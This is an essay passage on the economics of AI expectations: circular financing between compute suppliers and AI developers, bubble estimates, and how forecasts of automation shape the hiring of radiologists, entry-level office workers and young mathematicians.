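Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 ran at an annual rate of $68 billion. If OpenAI earned as much, their combined revenue would be $136 billion a year, less than the $195 billion even before staff costs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the four companies also use AI to sell advertising and improve their own products, and they rent computers to thousands of other businesses. Some of the $740 billion is also unrelated to AI.

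Growth as fast as Anthropic's could close the gap. If total AI revenue tripled once or twice, the spending of 2026 would look reasonable. But chip makers' sales do not help to close it. Wang and Chen report that Nvidia had $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter, and they treat this as evidence that the boom has real foundations. It shows that Nvidia is profitable, but much of that revenue is the same capital spending, recorded by the seller, and users of AI still have to pay for it eventually.

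### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some of the demand for compute comes from companies that sellers of compute helped to finance. Microsoft, for example, helped to finance OpenAI. Wachter and Wachter base part of their forecast of Amazon's 2027 spending on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use seven gigawatts of Amazon's own chips.

Such a deal can mislead shareholders. In a made-up example, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a $6 billion profit. In net terms, it has spent $4 billion making chips and received a stake in the developer that it values at $10 billion. If shareholders value the chip maker at 20 times its profit, they may think it is worth $120 billion more, though no user of AI has paid anything yet. The chip maker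 can then sell shares at the higher price to finance another customer.

This can sustain the loop from forecast to capability, because the developer gets real chips and may use them to build something people want. A supplier may also know more about future demand than outside investors do, and its investment is a costly signal that it expects the developer to succeed, though in the example the signal costs $4 billion, not the announced $10 billion. But if users do not appear, the chip maker loses a customer and the value of its stake at the same time. Its share price falls, it can no longer finance other developers, and they too cancel orders. Large purchase commitments such as Anthropic's can also spread the damage from a struggling developer to everyone who built data centres for it.

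A useful measure of the danger is the share of a developer's bills that its own customers cover. A developer that pays $8 billion of a $10 billion bill from sales could survive losing its supplier's help, but one that pays only $1 billion from sales could not. Wang and Chen consider circular financing a risk if it becomes large or depends on debt, but they note that households have not borrowed heavily to join the boom the way they did before the housing crash.

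The largest companies could once pay for data centres with money from their other businesses. The Next Web reported that by October 2026 the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more than their operations brought in. Meta announced plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares, according to *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026). These companies' building plans now depend more on what outside investors believe.

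### Estimates of a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits cannot justify. Researchers look for indirect signs of a bubble because they cannot observe that part directly without knowing future profits.

Researchers at London Business School and Cambridge had a language model read about 796,000 articles from 170 years of *The Economist* and score those about financial markets for signs of speculation. Three statistical models then turned the scores into probabilities of a bubble. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) gives a probability of 97% for September 2026, compared with 94% before the dot-com crash, but this is a single figure rather than one for each model. The researchers found that journalists often warn of bubbles that never burst, and tried to correct for this by comparing the warnings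 with their usual level. However, there were few great bubbles in those 170 years to learn from, and journalists who remember the dot-com crash may now be quicker to warn of another.

Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, put the probability of a bubble at 70% in November 2026. He looks for four signs: high prices, a widespread belief that there is a bubble, inflows of new money, and companies selling more shares than they buy back. The last sign was missing in January. By his count, American companies had sold a net $2.4 trillion of shares over twelve months by November, but $2.2 trillion of this was SpaceX, which his method counts at its full market value when it listed. Even without SpaceX, companies sold a net $192 billion, whereas a year earlier they had bought back a net $69 billion.

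Lamont told Lichtenberg that he was not sure whether companies were selling shares because the shares were overpriced or because they needed to pay for data centres. He called the market possibly overvalued but "not absurdly overvalued". One of his conditions for being certain of a bubble was a successful share offering by Anthropic, which took place the same week.

Wang and Chen reviewed evidence including profits, the pattern of price rises, investor sentiment and the time needed to earn back capital spending. They proposed statistical tests for these but based their conclusion mainly on existing research. They found "localized bubble dynamics", with the greatest risk in private AI developers, speculative data-centre projects and software companies with thin profits. The largest chip and cloud companies were much better supported by actual earnings. This breakdown is more useful than a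 single probability, but the groups are less separate than it suggests, because the stronger companies' customers include the weaker ones.

The boom may not be a bubble even if some of the investments fail. *European Central Bank Warns That AI Crash Is Looming* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that economists at the bank give this as one of two explanations for the boom. Suppose a share will be worth $1,000 if AI transforms the economy and $50 if it does not, and that the chance of transformation is 10%. A fair price is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = $145. There is then a 90% chance that the price will fall by about two-thirds, even though investors made no mistake. The economists' other explanation is that investors are overconfident. They expect a correction at some point under either explanation, so a crash would not show which was right.

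### If the shares fall

A crash in AI shares would not by itself show that AI had failed. Internet companies were badly overpriced in 1999, but the internet still became central to the economy. A technology can also disappoint investors who paid a fair price for a reasonable gamble. Falling share prices are evidence about AI's capabilities only if something about those capabilities caused the fall, such as a series of expensive models that were each no better than the one before.

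A crash could still delay AGI by cutting off money for new chips. In Caballero's model, a late correction leaves the installed capital in place, as the fibre crash did, but AI chips age much faster than fibre. If they lose a quarter of their value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, 42% of the value remains after three years without new purchases. The buildings and grid connections would last longer, and researchers would keep the methods they had discovered. Developers with paying customers could keep buying some chips, but those that relied on investors' belief in AGI would have to stop buying or sell themselves to someone with cash.

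## Hiring and career choices made in anticipation of AI

A forecast of job losses can begin to come true without any money reaching AI developers. If employers stop hiring people whose work they expect AI to take over, or students avoid a profession they expect to disappear, the economy loses jobs and skills whether or not AI can do the work yet.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that software would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since said he spoke too broadly, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

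### Radiologists after the warning

American hospitals did not take Hinton's advice. In 2026 they offered 1,241 training places in diagnostic radiology, nearly 10% more than in 2022, and filled 97.6% of them (RT Medical, 2026). Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that radiologists earned an average of $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period, so radiologists' purchasing power rose by about 9%. Other surveys give higher figures, such as the $571,000 for 2025 reported in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

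Hinton was right that software would do well on tests. A model released in 2017 detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and American regulators have cleared more than 700 radiology models. But Works in Progress reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a different hospital. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed. Researchers who followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 also found that the radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images.

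Meanwhile, doctors ordered more scans. Marit Health's *The Radiology Shortage AI Was Supposed to Prevent*, a company blog post, cites a study of 167 American practices in which the number of examinations rose by 31% between early 2018 and early 2024. The average radiologist read 49.1 examinations a day at the start and 49.4 at the end, so the practices needed about 30% more days of radiologists' work.

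Marit Health's own figures do not support its claim that Hinton's 2016 forecast caused the present shortage of radiologists by frightening students away. The share of American medical graduates applying to radiology reached its low of 3.8% in 2015, the year before the forecast. By 2023 it was back to 5.9%, the highest since 2010, according to Radiology Business' *This year’s radiology match was the most competitive since 2001* (2023).

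The forecast put some students off radiology. Ridley, in *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology*, describes a survey of 463 American medical students in early 2020. Without AI, 21.4% would have made radiology their first choice, but only 17.7% did when they took AI into account, about one-sixth fewer. These students were unusually interested in radiology, so the drop may not be the same among others. RT Medical reports that in a more recent survey of 401 Canadian students and trainee doctors, only 2.5% called AI "extremely influential" in their choice of specialty.

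Even losing one in six applicants would hardly have changed how many radiologists hospitals trained, because there were more applicants than places. In 2023, 2,014 people applied to diagnostic radiology, and programmes in all branches of radiology had 1,356 places. The number of places depends largely on government funding, which Congress capped in 1997. Applications have fallen by 14% since 2023, but hospitals still have about 1.4 applicants for each place. Hinton's forecast seems to have reduced the number of applicants without causing the shortage of radiologists.

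### When a firm stops training

Few professions have a queue of applicants and government-funded training. In most office jobs, each employer decides whether to train beginners. The Stanford Social Innovation Review points out that entry-level jobs get work done and also teach people to do harder work. An employer that expects AI to take over the harder work has less reason to pay for that training.

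Suppose that training a beginner costs a firm $50,000 more than the beginner's work is worth. The firm then gains $20,000 a year for as long as it needs that person's skills. If it needs them for *n* years and the interest rate is *i*, its total gain in today's money is

20,000 × (1 − (1 + *i*)^(−*n*)) / *i* − 50,000.

| Years the firm expects to need the skills | Gain at 4% interest | Gain at 10% interest |
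|---|---|---|
| 5 | +$39,000 | +$26,000 |
| 3 | +$5,500 | −$300 |
| 2 | −$12,300 | −$15,300 |

A firm that lowers its estimate from five years to two will stop hiring beginners today, even if it is wrong about AI. Higher interest rates also discourage training, but in this example they change the decision only when the gain from training was already small.

If many firms stop training, experienced workers become scarce a few years later. Whether firms then turn to AI depends on its cost. Suppose an experienced accountant costs $100,000 a year and the shortage would raise this to $130,000. If AI can do the same job for $120,000, including the cost of checking its work, no firm would have bought it before the shortage, but many will now. Students then see accounting jobs disappearing and choose other careers. The forecast has come true even though AI is no better or cheaper than before.

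If AI would cost $200,000, or can't do the whole job, firms have to pay the higher salary caused by a shortage of accountants. More students then choose accounting, which makes the forecast self-defeating. If AI costs only $80,000, firms would have switched to it anyway. The forecast is therefore self-fulfilling only when the cost of AI lies between the old salary and the higher one. Slow training makes a self-fulfilling forecast more likely, because AI may become cheaper before new accountants qualify. In Citrini's scenario, layoffs reduce spending, which leads to more layoffs, though this loop can run even while the economy is growing.

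Radiology did not follow the first path because hospitals could not buy a complete substitute for a radiologist at any price.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

When a company cuts jobs and mentions AI, the software may already be doing the work, or managers may only expect that it soon will. AI may also be an excuse for cuts they would have made anyway, since investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak sales. Block's shares, for example, jumped after it gave AI as the reason for its layoffs.

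*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss well over 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count includes only announced layoffs for which the company named AI as the reason. It leaves out hiring freezes and jobs eliminated when someone leaves, which are the most likely ways for employers to act on expectations about AI. Using a model that tries to include such effects, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month.

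The number of job cuts attributed to AI seems to depend partly on the reasons companies choose to give. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, recorded 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. A change in AI's usefulness does not explain this 97% drop. A few large announcements may explain the peak in May, and some companies may have found it wiser to give other reasons. Economic conditions are now the most common reason given for job cuts in 2026.

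Some of the layoffs probably reflect work that AI already does. Goldman found the clearest weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, which involve tasks that current models can handle. It also found that employment had grown more slowly in service industries that used AI more. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August Goldman's economists still thought the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", but that a memo from October described them spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

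Companies may also cut staff to pay for AI. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that the money for some jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. A company that moves $10 million from salaries to computing because it expects AI to pay off is acting on a forecast, and some of its employees lose their jobs even if the AI turns out to be useless. The same spending creates jobs elsewhere. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs above trend since 2022, although those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

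Larger cuts may come with the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that Joseph Briggs of Goldman expects AI to displace about one worker in 11 and finds that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns. If they do so again, falling sales and AI will both be plausible causes of the layoffs, and a forecaster who predicted mass unemployment from AI could cite them as proof.

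### Jobs that never appeared

Layoff counts leave out people who were never hired. In a November 2026 report, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US tried to estimate how many there were. They projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present and compared the result with actual employment. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that there were 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million the trend would have produced. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

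The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed trend. The gap would disappear if factors unrelated to AI, such as an ageing population, made annual white-collar employment growth two-thirds of a percentage point lower after 2019. Its size also depends on which jobs are included. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, finds a gap twice as large in finance, information, and professional and business services.

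Younger workers seem to have lost the most. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% below its expected level (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). An occupation is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. Exposure doesn't show whether a particular employer uses AI for those tasks, so the result is consistent both with employers having automated the work and with employers waiting to automate it.

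Hiring at the largest technology companies has also shifted towards experienced people. Minnesota's CareerForce cites figures from the investment firm SignalFire showing that these companies hire less than half as many new graduates as in 2019, and that graduates' share of their hires has fallen from 15% to 7%. The two figures imply that total hiring was about the same as in 2019, so a general hiring slowdown cannot explain the change. The shift could be due to AI, or to earlier layoffs that left many experienced engineers looking for work.

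A survey of employers suggests the opposite trend. In the spring of 2026, the Strada Institute, which studies education and work, asked nearly 1,500 executives and senior recruiters about entry-level hiring. Among employers that had at least explored using AI, 46% increased it in 2025 and 13% reduced it, according to the Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). These are percentages of employers, not jobs, so total entry-level hiring could still have fallen if the employers that reduced it made larger changes. The Chamber concludes that AI is increasing entry-level hiring more than it is reducing it, but some companies may have hired more people simply because they were growing.

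### Interest rates and earlier over-hiring

The timing of the decline in office jobs is the best argument that something other than AI started it. *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (Axios, 2026) reports that employment in finance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, so employers could not yet have been replacing office workers with it or planning to. By then, the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates quickly since March, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic were beginning to lay people off.

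Hiring has also been weak well beyond the jobs AI might do. LinkedIn's *A New World of Work* (2026) reported in January that hiring was about 20% below its pre-pandemic level and cited interest rates, economic uncertainty and the after-effects of the pandemic. According to Irwin and Brown, the researchers who found 1.5 million missing jobs accept that higher rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of them.

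Some companies must have hired too many people, but over-hiring does not easily explain a gap this large. If it were the cause, employment would have risen above its trend and then returned to it. Levanon finds that employment in his three sectors only just reached the old trend by late 2022 and then fell further and further below it. The information sector, which includes many technology companies, accounts for only about 246,000 of his 3 million missing jobs.

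The interest-rate explanation has held up better. Although the Federal Reserve began lowering its short-term rate in 2024, long-term real rates in March 2026 were still well above their 2010s average. But high rates usually reduce output as well as hiring, and Axios reports that output in these sectors has kept growing while employment has fallen by 1.9%. AI could explain this, but so could ordinary cost-cutting, which the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists alongside AI.

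Job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence of AI's role. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries where many companies use AI, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. But some industries are more sensitive to interest rates than others, and the heaviest users of AI include the technology companies that over-hired. The most plausible account is that higher rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline, and that AI has prolonged it, especially for beginners. It is still unknown how much of AI's contribution comes from expectations.

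### Telling the causes apart

Researchers could learn more by following individual companies than by refining the national totals.

| What to look for | AI already does the work | Managers expect AI to do it | AI is an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in the team before the cut | Heavy | Light, with plans for more | Light, with no firm plans |
| Sales before the cut | Often steady or growing | Often steady or growing | Often weak |
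| Remaining staff | Produce more in the same hours | Work longer or leave work undone | Have less work to do |
| Later hiring for the same jobs | Rare | Resumes if AI disappoints | Resumes when business improves |

The Census Bureau already asks American businesses whether they use AI. Lichtenberg's report on Goldman's layoff count puts the latest share of workplaces using it at 25.0%, and at more than 60% in computing and publishing. Linking these answers to the same businesses' payroll records could show whether hiring falls before or after a company starts using AI. A fall among companies that don't yet use AI but plan to within six months would be the clearest sign that expectations alone are reducing employment. The bureau widened its question in November 2025, so researchers would have to use answers from after that date.

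Comparing beginners with experienced staff in the same company would help to rule out interest rates and weak sales as explanations, since these affect both groups, although beginners usually suffer more in any slowdown. Data on working hours would also help to show whether companies cut staff before AI could replace them. Wilkins cites a report by the software company ActivTrak that people who use AI at work work 90 minutes a day longer than those who don't. This could mean that companies did cut staff too early, but busy people may also be more likely to use AI.

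### Young mathematicians

Mathematicians have more reason to think AI can already do part of their job than radiologists had in 2016. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help.

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. Asked how their chance of staying in academic mathematics had changed "over the last couple of months", about 70% said it had fallen and 9% said it had risen, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. Also, 77% felt less motivated to do research.

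Respondents volunteered, so people worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents had considered changing their plans because of AI, but only about 8% had decided to. Attitudes may also depend on which mathematicians are asked. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians, ranging from new graduate students to well-known professors, and many of the mathematicians were optimistic about their own work.

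These answers combine a reaction to what AI can do with a guess about what universities will do. Only 13% of those who described how they used AI had generated a complete proof with it, while 85% used it to search the literature. But 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a tenure-track post. Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, so better theorem-proving software need not reduce the number of posts. The number could still fall if administrators assume that people are no longer needed to do mathematics, or if so many students leave that departments have nobody to teach. Romero fears the second outcome, because people who leave now will not be there to train the next generation.

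Students who leave a field because the odds of a post look hopeless may also improve the odds for those who stay, as long as the number of posts falls by a smaller proportion than the number of candidates. Suppose 100 young mathematicians compete for 20 permanent posts, so each has a 20% chance on average. If universities cut the posts to 15 but 40 candidates leave, the other 60 each have a 25% chance on average.

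Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to keep training mathematicians because society will need people who understand the mathematics that AI produces. They propose that departments hire based on talks, discussion and oral examinations instead of relying mainly on published papers. A young mathematician's career would then depend less on proving a theorem before a machine does.
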